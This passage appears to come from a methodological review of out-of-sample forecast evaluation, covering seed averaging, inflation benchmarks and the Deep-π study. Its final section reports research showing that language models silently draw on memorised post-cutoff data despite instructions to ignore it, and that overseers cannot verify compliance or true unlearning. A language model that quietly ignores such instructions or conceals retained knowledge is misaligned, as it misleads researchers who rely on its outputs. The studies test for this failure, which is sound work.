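Averaging ten runs removes 90 percent of the loss from run-to-run variation. If $V$ is a tenth of $M$, the RMSE is higher than that of an infinite average by 4.9 percent with one run, 1.0 percent with five, 0.5 percent with ten and 0.05 percent with 100. For the accuracy of the forecast itself, 10 to 20 runs are usually enough.

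Measuring a small difference between two models takes more runs. The standard deviation of the averaged forecast's RMSE falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. For Fen and Undavia's network, it would be about 0.02 with 10 runs and 0.006 with 100. They would have needed about 16 runs to measure a lead of 0.03 with a standard error half that size. More runs reduce the randomness from training but not the uncertainty from having only 46 scored quarters.

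*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) proves a general version of the result. For any learning method, averaging enough models trained on random subsamples of the data makes two seeds unlikely to give very different predictions. But subsampling leaves each model little data when the training window is short. Averaging runs trained on the full window avoids this problem.

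### Sharing computing between runs and re-estimation

The cost of an evaluation is the number of re-estimations times the number of runs, for each horizon. With a test set of 46 quarters, a researcher could choose among these plans:

| Plan | Trainings per horizon |
|---|---|
| Train once, 100 runs | 100 |
| Re-estimate every year, 10 runs | 120 |
| Re-estimate every quarter, 10 runs | 460 |
| Re-estimate every quarter, 100 runs | 4,600 |

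Re-estimating the network every year with 10 runs takes only a fifth more computing than Fen and Undavia's plan. In the example above, the forecasts are about half a percent less accurate, but the network's weights are never more than a year old. For most macroeconomic studies, this is a better use of computing than 100 runs of a network trained once.

Zanotti's retail study, in which infrequent retraining barely harmed point forecasts, also supports averaging fewer runs, since combinations of two or three models were often nearly as accurate as larger combinations. However, he combined different kinds of models, whose errors vary more than those of repeated runs of one model, so a researcher with a single network probably needs more than three runs.

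Re-estimating a network with fresh random weights at every forecast origin also makes the reported RMSE vary less between runs, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over the quarters. If the researcher trains the network only once, a lucky set of starting weights affects every forecast in the evaluation sample. Recording the seeds keeps the result reproducible.

Comparing window lengths multiplies the number of trainings again. Three lengths with quarterly re-estimation and 10 runs need 1,380 trainings per horizon. With one run per length, a researcher cannot tell the effect of the window from the effect of the seed. Every length should get the same number of runs, because averaging lowers the RMSE and would favour a length with more runs. Short windows probably need averaging most, since the starting weights matter more when there are fewer observations.

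### Reporting the spread

A useful report gives the RMSE of the averaged forecast as the main result, along with the number of runs. It also gives the mean and standard deviation of the RMSE over single runs, the number of runs discarded, and the reason for discarding them. The weather study, for instance, kept 20 of its 50 runs, chosen by their accuracy in the last year of the training data. If the benchmark is also a network, it should have as many runs as the model under test.

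Many studies in 2026 still rely on a single seed for most results. *TinyCast* reports the spread over three runs of its final model and states that all its other comparisons use one run each. *OrangeTree* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model that combines linear equations and decision trees, also uses one fixed seed for its main results and checks five seeds on three data sets. On the smallest data set, the standard deviation of the mean squared error across seeds was 0.008, compared with 0.001 on the other two. The model's average error there was 0.432, compared with 0.438 for its closest rival, so its lead was smaller than the typical difference between two of its own runs.

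## Choosing benchmark forecasters and matching their information

An RMSE of one percentage point was excellent for a forecast of US inflation in the 1970s but poor for one in the 1990s. The relative RMSE, which divides a model's RMSE by that of a benchmark forecast, corrects for this difference, but changing the benchmark can affect it more than changing the model does.

If a series with variance $V$ follows a first-order autoregression with slope $\rho$ around a constant mean, the mean squared error one quarter ahead is $(1-\rho^2)V$ for a model with exactly the right coefficients, $2(1-\rho)V$ for a no-change forecast and $V$ for a forecast that always equals the mean. The model's relative RMSE is then $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ against no change and $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ against the mean.

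| Slope ρ | Relative RMSE against no change | Relative RMSE against the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.44 |

When the slope is zero, past values of the series do not help predict it, but the model still beats the no-change forecast by 29 percent.

### No change and the historical mean

The no-change forecast uses only the latest observation and has no parameters to estimate, so the length of the training window does not affect it. It suits series that behave much like random walks, such as exchange rates, for which Meese and Rogoff made it the standard benchmark. It is a weak benchmark for quarterly US GDP growth, whose AR(1) slope is roughly 0.3.

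The historical mean forecasts the target with the average of its past values over the training window. For GDP growth more than two quarters ahead, it is hard to beat. Nyman and Ormerod (2016), in *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, regressed actual US growth on the average SPF forecast for 1990Q2 to 2016Q2. The adjusted $R^2$ was 0.23 one quarter ahead but only 0.009 three quarters ahead, so at the longer horizon the survey forecasts were almost no better than a constant, even after being rescaled to fit the actual data. How hard the mean is to beat depends on its window. US growth slowed after 2000, so an average that starts in 1960 forecasts too much growth in later years and is easy to beat.

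### Autoregressions

An autoregression also uses only the target's own past, but it estimates how quickly the series returns to normal. The researcher must choose the number of lags, the window and whether to model the level or the change. In *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, Stock and Watson (2007) modelled the change in inflation, chose the lags with the Akaike criterion (which weighs fit against the number of coefficients) and estimated on an expanding window from 1960. Autoregressions remain hard to beat, as Fen and Undavia found in their test without a recession.

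### Atkeson and Ohanian's average

For inflation, the best-known simple benchmark comes from Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*. It predicts that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year:

$$\hat\pi_{t+4|t} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\pi_t + \pi_{t-1} + \pi_{t-2} + \pi_{t-3}\right)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the annualised inflation rate in quarter $t$. With monthly data the average covers twelve months. The forecast ignores unemployment, which economists had long used to predict inflation through the Phillips curve, the idea that low unemployment pushes inflation up.

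Atkeson and Ohanian compared a simple inflation forecast with three Phillips curve models for 1984 to 1999, and none of the models was more accurate. According to Clement (2001), in *The Magic's Gone*, the simple forecast was 88 percent more accurate than a textbook Phillips curve and at least 4 percent better than a model that used an index of 85 activity indicators. A third model, which used lagged unemployment and inflation, was roughly as accurate as the simple forecast. The models predicted whether inflation would rise or fall no better than a coin flip. Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that economists should stop looking for a Phillips curve that forecasts inflation.

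That conclusion was too broad, because their result depends on the period and the horizon. Stock and Watson repeated the comparison for the GDP price index over two periods. The next table shows their ratios of mean squared errors, converted to RMSEs relative to the expanding-window autoregression. The first row gives the autoregression's own RMSE in percentage points.

| Forecast | 1970–83, 1 quarter | 1970–83, 4 quarters | 1984–2004, 1 quarter | 1984–2004, 4 quarters |
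|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding autoregression (RMSE) | 1.72 | 1.89 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Atkeson and Ohanian's average | 1.40 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| Autoregression, 40-quarter rolling window | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| Trend model with changing volatility | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Between the two periods, the Phillips curve's four-quarter-ahead forecasts went from 6 percent better than the autoregression's to 22 percent worse. The average of the past year was a poor forecast one quarter ahead in both periods, and before 1984 it was poor at every horizon compared with the trend model. Stock and Watson also warn that chance plays a large part in these results, since the four-quarter ratios of mean squared errors have standard errors of 0.05 to 0.20.

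### Stock and Watson's trend model

The autoregression's error fell by two thirds between the two periods, while the models that added information to past inflation lost their advantage. Stock and Watson explain both changes with one model, which splits inflation into a trend $\tau_t$ and a temporary disturbance $\eta_t$:

$$\pi_t = \tau_t + \eta_t, \qquad \tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The forecast for every future quarter is the current estimate of the trend. When the trend moves a lot, the latest quarter says most about where it is now. When it hardly moves, averaging over many quarters removes more of the noise. With constant variances, the best forecast gives the inflation rate of $j$ quarters ago the weight $(1-\theta)\theta^j$, where

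$$\theta = \frac{q + 2 - \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}, \qquad q = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_\eta^2}$$

For 1960 to 1983, Stock and Watson estimate a standard deviation of 0.91 points for the trend shocks and 0.66 for the temporary ones, which gives $\theta = 0.28$. For 1984 to 2004, they estimate 0.26 and 0.61, which gives $\theta = 0.66$. The weights on the latest four quarters are then about 0.73, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01 in the first period and 0.34, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.10 in the second. Atkeson and Ohanian's four weights of 0.25 are close to the second set and far from the first. Their forecast therefore did well four quarters ahead after 1984 and badly one quarter ahead in the 1970s.

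The model also accounts for the smaller errors. Its expected squared error four quarters ahead fell from 1.99 to 0.35, mostly because the part due to future shifts in the trend fell from 1.57 to 0.13. Inflation is easier to forecast when its trend is steady, but a simple average can then follow the trend almost as well as an elaborate model.

Phillips curve models also became less accurate relative to the benchmark for two other reasons. Unemployment and output became less volatile after the mid-1980s, so they explained less of the variation in inflation even if their effect on it stayed the same. The models also contained an autoregression, which needs many lags to approximate the slowly declining weights of the second period, and each extra coefficient adds estimation error. Stock and Watson do not settle why the trend became less volatile. Better monetary policy is the obvious candidate,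 but they do not test it.

The version that has become a standard benchmark, unobserved components with stochastic volatility (UC-SV), lets the two variances drift over time, so the weights adjust automatically. A single number $\gamma$ controls how fast the variances can change. Stock and Watson set it to 0.2 using the whole sample, so they do not count the model's errors as pseudo-out-of-sample. A simpler alternative, which re-estimates $\theta$ on a 40-quarter rolling window, did almost as well. In four-quarter-ahead forecasts of the consumer price index (CPI) after 1984, UC-SV was less accurate than the expanding autoregression, with a relative RMSE of 1.03, while Atkeson and Ohanian's average was more accurate, at 0.88. A researcher who forecasts the CPI should therefore report more than one of these benchmarks.

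### Professional forecasters and Federal Reserve staff

The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) began in 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed took it over in 1990. About 40 economists at banks, consultancies and universities forecast the current quarter and the next four. Researchers generally use the median forecast. The forecasters can use any model, any data published by the deadline and their own judgement.

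The largest comparisons have favoured judgemental forecasts. In *Forecasting Inflation* (2013), Faust and Wright found that judgemental forecasts of US inflation beat a long list of models, often by a wide margin. A smooth path from a survey's forecast for the current quarter to its long-run forecast did nearly as well as the survey itself. Most of the survey's advantage therefore comes from good estimates of current inflation and of the level to which it will return. Forecasters can use both numbers in a model, so the smooth path is a benchmark that is easy to compute and hard to beat.

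For GDP, the advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens, as it did in Fen and Undavia's comparison. Nyman and Ormerod point out that the SPF's average forecast three quarters ahead never showed falling output between 1970 and 2016, although the United States had several recessions in that period.

Federal Reserve staff prepare forecasts for each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, traditionally in a document called the Greenbook. They combine models with judgement, and their cut-off dates follow the committee's calendar, so a researcher has to match a model's data to the date of each document. The Federal Reserve publishes the forecasts only after several years, so they can't be used for recent quarters. Until about 1991 the staff forecast better than commercial forecasters. From 1992 to 2001 they did better only for inflation at very short horizons, and both groups became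 less accurate relative to naive benchmarks. Atkeson and Ohanian found that the staff's inflation errors for 1984 to 1996 were 1.01 times those of the simple average they used as a benchmark.

### Benchmarks with a handicap

Researchers usually spend far more time on their own model than on the benchmark. In Stock and Watson's second period, an autoregression's four-quarter-ahead forecasts had an 8 percent larger error with a 40-quarter rolling window than with an expanding one. A new model that exactly tied with the expanding version would therefore look better than the rolling one, but 6 percent worse than Atkeson and Ohanian's average. For a fair comparison, researchers should choose the benchmark's window and lags by the same procedure, and on the same earlier data, as the model's.

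Too many coefficients also weaken a benchmark. Nyman and Ormerod compared a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with a regression on four lags of four variables. The regression had 17 coefficients and only 80 quarters in its first training window. With that window, estimation noise alone adds about a quarter to the regression's expected squared error, by the approximation for regressions with many parameters. Beating it is therefore weak evidence for the forest, and an autoregression or a penalised regression would have been a better benchmark.

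Another way to treat the models equally is to tune none of them. *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (2026) compares 3,968 randomly generated combinations of predictors with traditional Phillips curves and univariate benchmarks, without any real-time optimisation. This removes the temptation to tune one side more carefully than the other, but forecasters would tune their models in practice, and some models gain more from tuning than others. The paper's new models beat traditional Phillips curves by a wide margin over the medium term. Atkeson and Ohanian's results make those curves a weak benchmark, so the comparison with the univariate benchmarks is more informative.

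### Scoring the survey on its own definition

Scoring the survey's forecasts against a variable other than the one it asked about adds an error that the forecasters did not make. For the first quarter of 2021, the Philadelphia Fed's *Stronger Economic Rebound with Lower Unemployment* (2021) lists median forecasts of 2.5 percent for CPI inflation, 2.4 for the price index of consumer spending, 2.0 for the GDP price index and 1.8 for CPI inflation excluding food and energy.

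Comparing growth rates computed with different formulas also introduces a small error. The Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* specifies compound annual rates, whereas Stock and Watson, like many economists, use logarithms. The two measures are close at 2 percent inflation, but a compound rate of 8 percent is 7.7 percent in logarithms. A survey forecast of 8 percent that was exactly right would show an error of 0.3 percentage points against an outcome measured in logarithms.

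Forecast horizons also need to match. The survey's first forecast is for the quarter in which the panel answers, and the panel already has some data for that quarter. Some researchers call this forecast one quarter ahead because the latest GDP figure is for the previous quarter. Others, including Nyman and Ormerod, use that term for the forecast for the next quarter. A table that mixes the two definitions gives one forecaster an extra quarter of information.

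### Matching the dates

According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021), the questionnaire goes out after the first GDP estimate is released at the end of a quarter's first month, and answers are due in the second month. Since 2005 the deadline has fallen in the second week of that month, a few days earlier than before.

| Date in 2021 | Event | Available to the panel? |
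|---|---|---|
| 28 January | First estimate of GDP for 2020Q4; questionnaire goes out | Yes |
| 4 February | Factory orders for December | Yes |
| 5 February | Employment report for January; trade balance for December | Yes |
| 9 February | Last forecasts arrive | |
| 10 February | CPI for January | No |
| Mid-February | Industrial production and retail sales for January | No |
| Late February | Second estimate of GDP for 2020Q4 | No |

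The dates for factory orders and trade come from a calendar that the bank Regions (2021) issued for that week. To match the panel, a model needs GDP up to the fourth quarter, employment up to January, the CPI and industrial production up to December, and market prices up to 9 February. No single cut-off month works for every series, because cutting at January gives the model price and production figures that the panel lacked, and cutting at December removes the January employment report, which the panel had.

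The CPI often comes out just after the survey deadline. In the second quarter of 2024, for example, the forecasters answered before the April CPI was released (CFO Brew, 2024). The Philadelphia Fed publishes its survey deadlines back to 1990, so a program can look up each one instead of assuming a month. The Fed is unsure of the timing before then, so in comparisons that start in 1968 it is uncertain which data the early forecasters had.

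Nyman and Ormerod's forest shows how much a mismatch can matter. Their main result is that a forecaster in the third quarter of 2007 could have predicted a fall in output of 2.6 percent for the first quarter of 2009, six quarters ahead. But by their description, they used the same training samples at every horizon, each ending one quarter before the target. The training data for that forecast would then have included five quarters of later outcomes, up to the fourth quarter of 2008, when output fell at a rate of 6.3 percent. This is the misplaced training pair again. The forecasts fit this reading, since the forest still predicted growth of 2.1 percent for the fourth quarter of 2008 and predicted a fall only for the next quarter, once the collapse would have entered the training data. The same flaw would affect their three-quarter forecasts, which seemed much better than the SPF's.

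### The Deep-π study

*Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026), a study of the inflation surge after the pandemic, involves most of these choices. It uses neural networks to turn 122 monthly US indicators into an estimate of trend inflation. The forecast combines that trend with the recent gap between inflation and the trend. In one version, which Montes-Galdón calls forward-looking, the networks learn to predict CPI inflation over the following twelve months. He tests both an "encoder" design, which compresses each month's indicators into one number, and an "attention" design, which first blends in past months with similar conditions.

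He re-estimated the models every month from December 2020 to November 2023 on data up to that month. All the data come from the September 2026 vintage, so the evaluation is quasi-real-time, whereas the SPF panel forecast in real time. The benchmarks are an autoregression with twelve lags, UC-SV, and Atkeson and Ohanian's average, all re-estimated monthly, along with the SPF median from twelve quarterly surveys.

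The survey forecasts are for quarters and the model's are for the twelve months after a given month. Montes-Galdón pairs each survey with the estimation that ends in the first month of its quarter, and weights the quarterly forecasts by the number of months that fall in the span. For the first survey of 2021 the span runs from February 2021 to January 2022. It takes two months from the first quarter, three from each of the next three, and one from the first quarter of 2022. With medians of 2.5, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.2 percent, this gives

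$$\frac{2(2.5) + 3(2.1) + 3(2.1) + 3(2.2) + 1(2.2)}{12} = 2.2$$

The conversion is sensible but not exact. The survey's quarterly CPI figure is the growth of the quarter's average price level over the previous quarter's average, which depends most on price changes around the start of the quarter. The figure for the first quarter of 2021 covers price changes from November to March, so the converted forecast refers on average to a period one month earlier than the target. This hardly matters when the forecasts are as flat as they were in early 2021, but it puts the panel at a slight disadvantage when inflation changes fast.

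The data cut-off favours the model more clearly. Montes-Galdón assumes that the panel knew the data up to the first month of the quarter. This is true for employment but not for the January 2021 CPI, which came out the day after the deadline. The extra month probably does not explain much of the result, because the model's trend was already around 4 percent on data that ended in December. Starting the model's forecast one month earlier for the series that the panel lacked would show whether it does.

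In that first survey the panel expected inflation of 2.2 percent. The model forecast 3.8 percent with the encoder and 3.9 percent with attention, and actual inflation was 7.3 percent. By the third quarter of 2021 the panel had raised its forecast only to 2.8 percent, while the model forecast 7.5 and 6.8 percent against an outcome of 8.1. The panel then predicted the fall in inflation much better than the model, which still forecast about 8 percent in the third quarter of 2022. The next table gives the RMSEs in percentage points.

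| Forecaster | Rise (2021Q1–2022Q2) | Fall (2022Q3–2023Q4) | All twelve surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF median | 4.29 | 0.51 | 3.05 |
| Forward-looking model, encoder | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Forward-looking model, attention | 2.15 | 2.13 | 2.14 |
| Autoregression, twelve lags | 2.47 | 1.69 | 2.12 |
| UC-SV | 2.82 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Atkeson and Ohanian's average | 3.46 | 3.02 | 3.25 |

The better of the two designs has a relative RMSE of 0.70 against the SPF but 1.01 against the autoregression, which needs only past inflation. The 30 percent gain over the SPF therefore mostly reflects the panel's poor forecasts, and the 122 indicators did not visibly improve the point forecasts. The result is similar over all 36 monthly origins, with errors over the next twelve months 4 to 7 percent larger than the autoregression's. The model did give better probabilities for the range of outcomes than the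 autoregression, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The panel's forecasts did badly in early 2021 and well in late 2022 for the same reason. They returned quickly to about 2 percent, the inflation rate the panel expected over the next ten years. In early 2021 that path was almost flat, and it was wrong by five percentage points. In late 2022 inflation did come down, and the forecasts had an RMSE of half a percentage point. Forecasts like these are hard to beat over decades of stable inflation, which make up most of the quarters in Faust and Wright's comparison.

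### What twelve surveys can show

The twelve surveys provide much less evidence than twelve non-overlapping surveys would. Each survey's target covers twelve months and the next starts three months later, so neighbouring targets share nine months. Together they cover only the 45 months from February 2021 to October 2024, which is less than four full years. The six surveys from the rise account for 99 percent of the panel's total squared error, and the first and third surveys of 2021 account for almost half.

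The surveys also cover only one inflation surge. Montes-Galdón did not run the monthly re-estimation on the 2010s, when inflation stayed low despite several predictions that it would rise. A model that tends to forecast high inflation would have done well in 2021 but given false alarms in the 2010s, and we cannot distinguish such a model from a good one with this evaluation. He also designed the model after the surge, knowing how it unfolded. He notes, for example, that treating the latest months differently in training would have made the trend rise later in 2021. He has a good reason for his choice, since the alternative would make the networks learn from new data a year late, but a forecaster in 2020 could not have known that it would matter so much.

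The autoregression's result is easier to trust than the model's, because nobody designed the autoregression with 2021 in mind. The study supports the modest claim that, in a surge, forecasts that follow recent inflation closely beat a panel that expects a return to normal. Showing that the indicators help would require running the same program from the 1980s onward, through the calm years as well as the surge, with the same benchmarks at every forecast origin.

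## Language models and other pre-trained forecasters

Pseudo-out-of-sample evaluation works because the researcher re-estimates the model at each forecast origin using only earlier data, so the parameters cannot depend on the future. Researchers cannot do this with language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a company trains the model on a huge body of text that ends at a cut-off date, and researchers can use only the finished model. The same is true of most time-series foundation models, which are neural networks trained on many data series from different fields.

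Let $C$ be the cut-off date, $x_t$ the data that the researcher supplies at origin $t$, and $\hat\theta_t$ the parameters estimated on data up to $t$. The loop calls for the forecast on the left, but a pre-trained model gives the one on the right:

$$f(x_t, \hat\theta_t) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad f(x_t, \hat\theta_C)$$

If the model's training cutoff $C$ is later than the forecast origin $t$, the weights may contain the outcome, and shortening the data in the prompt changes only the input $x_t$, not the weights. If $t$ is later than $C$, the weights can't contain the outcome. The evaluation then follows the fixed scheme, because the same weights are used at every origin and become more out of date as $t$ advances.

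Window length also means something different for pre-trained models. *MACROCAST* treats the "context window", the past observations supplied to a foundation model before it forecasts, as the counterpart of the estimation window. This comparison is only partly right, because the model's weights also reflect its pre-training data. Supplying 40 quarters instead of 160 shortens the input but leaves the pre-training data unchanged.

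### How well models recall past figures

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested GPT-4o's recall directly by giving it the name of a series and a date and asking for the value. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024 with a training cut-off in October 2023. The next table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Series | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
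|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |

For dates before the cut-off, the model gave the unemployment rate almost exactly, with no other data in the prompt. A "forecast" of those years can therefore be accurate without any forecasting skill. The model's figures for dates after the cut-off are much less accurate, but they cover only 17 months, or six quarters for GDP.

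How well language models recall past economic data varies between models and series. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) averaged ten answers per quarter from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For the 2010s, the RMSE was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for revised GDP growth, whose quarterly swings the model mostly missed.

The errors for GDP also reflect a mix of vintages. When Crane and colleagues asked for the revised figure, the answers were closest to a weighted average with 0.59 on the revised figure and 0.41 on the first release. When they asked for the first release, the weight on it rose only to 0.66. A language model's recall of past data therefore does not match any single vintage, and using it in a "real-time" evaluation brings in later revisions that nobody can remove.

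Crane and colleagues also tested whether GDP growth in the next quarter affects the model's recalled value for the current one. They told the model to ignore later information and defined the surprise as the difference between next quarter's growth and the SPF forecast. From 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, a surprise of one percentage point was associated with a recalled value 0.16 points higher, controlling for current and past growth. The relationship appears only with those controls, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

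### Telling the model to ignore the future

Many studies try to recreate the forecast origin by giving the model an instruction such as "use only data before 2010". Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a similar instruction and asked whether GDP growth would exceed 2.5 percent. The model was right in 97.6 percent of the quarters before the cut-off in the instruction and 98.0 percent of those after it, but in only 40 percent of the quarters after its actual training cut-off.

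They also prove that a researcher can never be certain that a model has followed an instruction to ignore what happened after the forecast date. A good forecast could come from skill or from recall, and a bad one could come from a model imitating a forecaster of the time. Fine-tuning a model to "forget" has the same weakness, because the researcher cannot tell whether the information is gone or the model is just not revealing it. The proof assumes that the researcher sees only the model's answers. Tests can still show that an instruction has failed.

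*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether a language model obeys an instruction to ignore knowledge from after a given date. It uses two prompts with the same economic figures, for example a Federal Reserve interest rate of 3.0 percent, GDP growth of 3.6 percent and inflation of 3.5 percent. Both prompts forbid any knowledge from after May 2002. One gives the date as May 2005 and asks for the interest rate a year later, while the other gives the date as February 2030. A model that obeyed the instruction should give the same answer to both.

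They did this for the interest rate, inflation and GDP growth at 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, drew 100 forecasts for each prompt and compared the two distributions. All three models they tested (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, leading open-weight models in 2025) failed. A second version, which moved the forbidden period up to the forecast date, gave the same result.

A model could also fail because it treats the year 2030 as special. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the knowledge limit to August 2025 and varied only the future date. They found much smaller differences. Their test shows that the instruction does not work reliably, but does not measure how much accuracy the leak adds.

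*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) applied the idea to general forecasting by giving nine models 470 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and telling them to use only knowledge from before a set date. The instruction did not work. If it had, the models would have done equally well on questions resolved before and after their real cut-offs.

Newer models may be better at following an instruction to ignore certain events. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked models to filter known events and then sort them by date. Most failures came from the filtering, but GPT-5 made no mistakes when it had a medium or high reasoning budget. This removes one cause of failure, but it does not show that the filtered-out events have no influence on a forecast, since they also shaped the model's weights.

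### Accuracy on either side of the cut-off

Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, compared a language model's forecasts for past dates with forecasts it made in real time. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, to forecast US CPI inflation. In October 2025 they asked it the same question for past dates from January 2019 to April 2024, telling it to ignore later information. Their benchmark was the Cleveland Fed's nowcast, which estimates a month's inflation before the official figure is published. They report ratios of mean squared errors of 2.2, 12.8 and 7.3 for the three periods below, and the table converts these ratios to RMSEs in percentage points.

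| Period | GPT-4 Turbo | Cleveland Fed | Relative RMSE | Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023, before the cut-off | 0.47 | 0.31 | 1.49 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 to April 2024, after the cut-off | 0.48 | 0.13 | 3.57 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025, live | 0.28 | 0.10 | 2.70 | 54% | 15% |

(The note under their own table reads the ratio the wrong way round. Values above 1 mean that the language model was less accurate.)

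GPT-4 Turbo's error hardly changed at the cut-off. The ratio jumped because inflation became calmer and the Cleveland Fed's error fell by more than half. The model also got the direction wrong in a much larger share of months, which supports the conclusion that the prompted forecasts overstated its skill.

Leakage is probably only part of the explanation. The model had no internet access and the prompt contained no data, so after the cut-off it lacked even last month's inflation rate, which the Cleveland Fed had. Eliseev and Seleznev call this loss of background knowledge "context bias". Alam and colleagues added search results to the prompt, which moved the forecasts more but did not clearly improve them.

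They also found one result that is hard to explain except by leakage. Of the inflation forecasts for May 2022 made with an origin of May 2021, 17.5 percent were 8.6 percent. Inflation had not exceeded 5 percent in the previous ten years, and the actual figure for May 2022 was 8.53 percent.

### Language models against forecasters and autoregressions

Early results looked very good for language models. According to *MACROCAST*, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici found in 2024 that a language model's inflation forecasts had lower mean squared errors than the SPF at most horizons. Crane and colleagues got similar results with one-quarter-ahead forecasts dated to the middle of each quarter, when the SPF panel answers. The model's RMSEs were comparable to the panel's and often somewhat lower. Both exercises relied on instructing the model not to use later information. Crane and colleagues distrust their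 result because their recall tests had shown signs of later information in the model's answers. They were also puzzled that telling the model to ignore the target quarter and everything after it made the answers only modestly less accurate.

Among evaluations of more recent models, the live test in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best protected against leakage. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3, all from 2025, could search the web and produced hourly nowcasts of 16 US indicators for releases from December 2025 to early May 2026. Every forecast came before the official release, so neither the model weights nor the web could contain the answer.

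Zhao and colleagues judge nowcasts mainly by how well they predict share price moves, rather than by relative RMSE. They take each nowcast's difference from the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of economists, and multiply it by that indicator's past effect on share prices. They then compare this implied move with the actual move around the release. A score of 0 matches the consensus, and a positive score beats it. GPT-5 tied with the consensus, scoring +0.004. The other three models scored below the consensus, but two of them beat an automatically chosen ARIMA model, a standard benchmark that uses only the series' own past. The smaller Qwen3 only matched the ARIMA model.

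The models tended to beat the consensus on production and housing, while CPI, retail sales and the price index of consumer spending accounted for 87 percent of the average model's shortfall. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models can find more high-frequency data on the web for production and housing.

The number of forecasts overstates the amount of evidence. The models made hundreds of thousands of nowcasts, but 16 indicators over five months give at most about 80 outcomes. In a separate betting exercise, GPT-5 placed 1,423 hourly bets on GDP in one window, and they all depended on a single release. The models were also forecasting figures due to be published a few weeks later, so the results provide little evidence of how well they would forecast growth or inflation a year ahead.

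In July and August 2026 Zhao and colleagues tested different ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.5. A plain prompt scored −0.080, and a team in which one agent researched and another checked scored +0.020. The team stayed closer to the consensus benchmark, which may explain much of its advantage. Its average predicted surprise was 0.26 standard units, against 0.97 for the plain prompt. Two months is too short a period to rank the designs.

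### Time-series foundation models

A time series foundation model forecasts a series from its past values without re-estimation, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), versions of the Moirai model beat a no-change forecast and an ARIMA model at several horizons for quarterly GDP and industry growth. Alam and colleagues warn that users who do not know which series and dates went into pre-training may unknowingly be running a pseudo-out-of-sample test.

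*MACROCAST* compares pre-trained forecasters with a model that has no access to data from after the forecast date. That model, a network with about one million parameters, was first trained on ten million artificial series. At each monthly data vintage, standard econometric models were fitted to the figures then available, and the network was tuned on new series simulated from them. Chronos-2 (120 million parameters) and Moirai2-Small (about 10 million) were tested as released.

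The test covers 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024, excluding forecasts for January to June 2020. It scores forecasts against the data vintage from about six months after each target. The table gives the median relative RMSE against a first-order autoregression.

| Model | Guarded against leakage | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | Yes | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.029 |
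| Factor model | Yes | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| Chronos-2 | No | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Moirai2-Small | No | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| *MACROCAST* | Yes | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.995 |

The gains over the autoregression are at most 3 percent and almost disappear after a year, though they are larger for some series. One month ahead, *MACROCAST* had a ratio of 0.75 for payroll employment but 0.96 for the unemployment rate, where Chronos-2 reached 0.81.

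Chronos-2 does not beat the autoregression by nearly as much as a model that had memorised the figures would, so direct recall seems weak here. Subtler leakage remains possible. Chronos-2 and Moirai2-Small had ratios as low as 0.6 to 0.7 for some housing series, and the test cannot show whether they came from skill or from earlier exposure to the data.

Under the guarded design, tuning takes nine minutes per vintage and a complete refresh takes up to 45 minutes. A single run over the 305 monthly origins therefore takes up to nine and a half days, before any averaging over random seeds.

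### Remedies and their costs

*Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for research with these models, argues that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design. Each available remedy sacrifices data, model quality or time.

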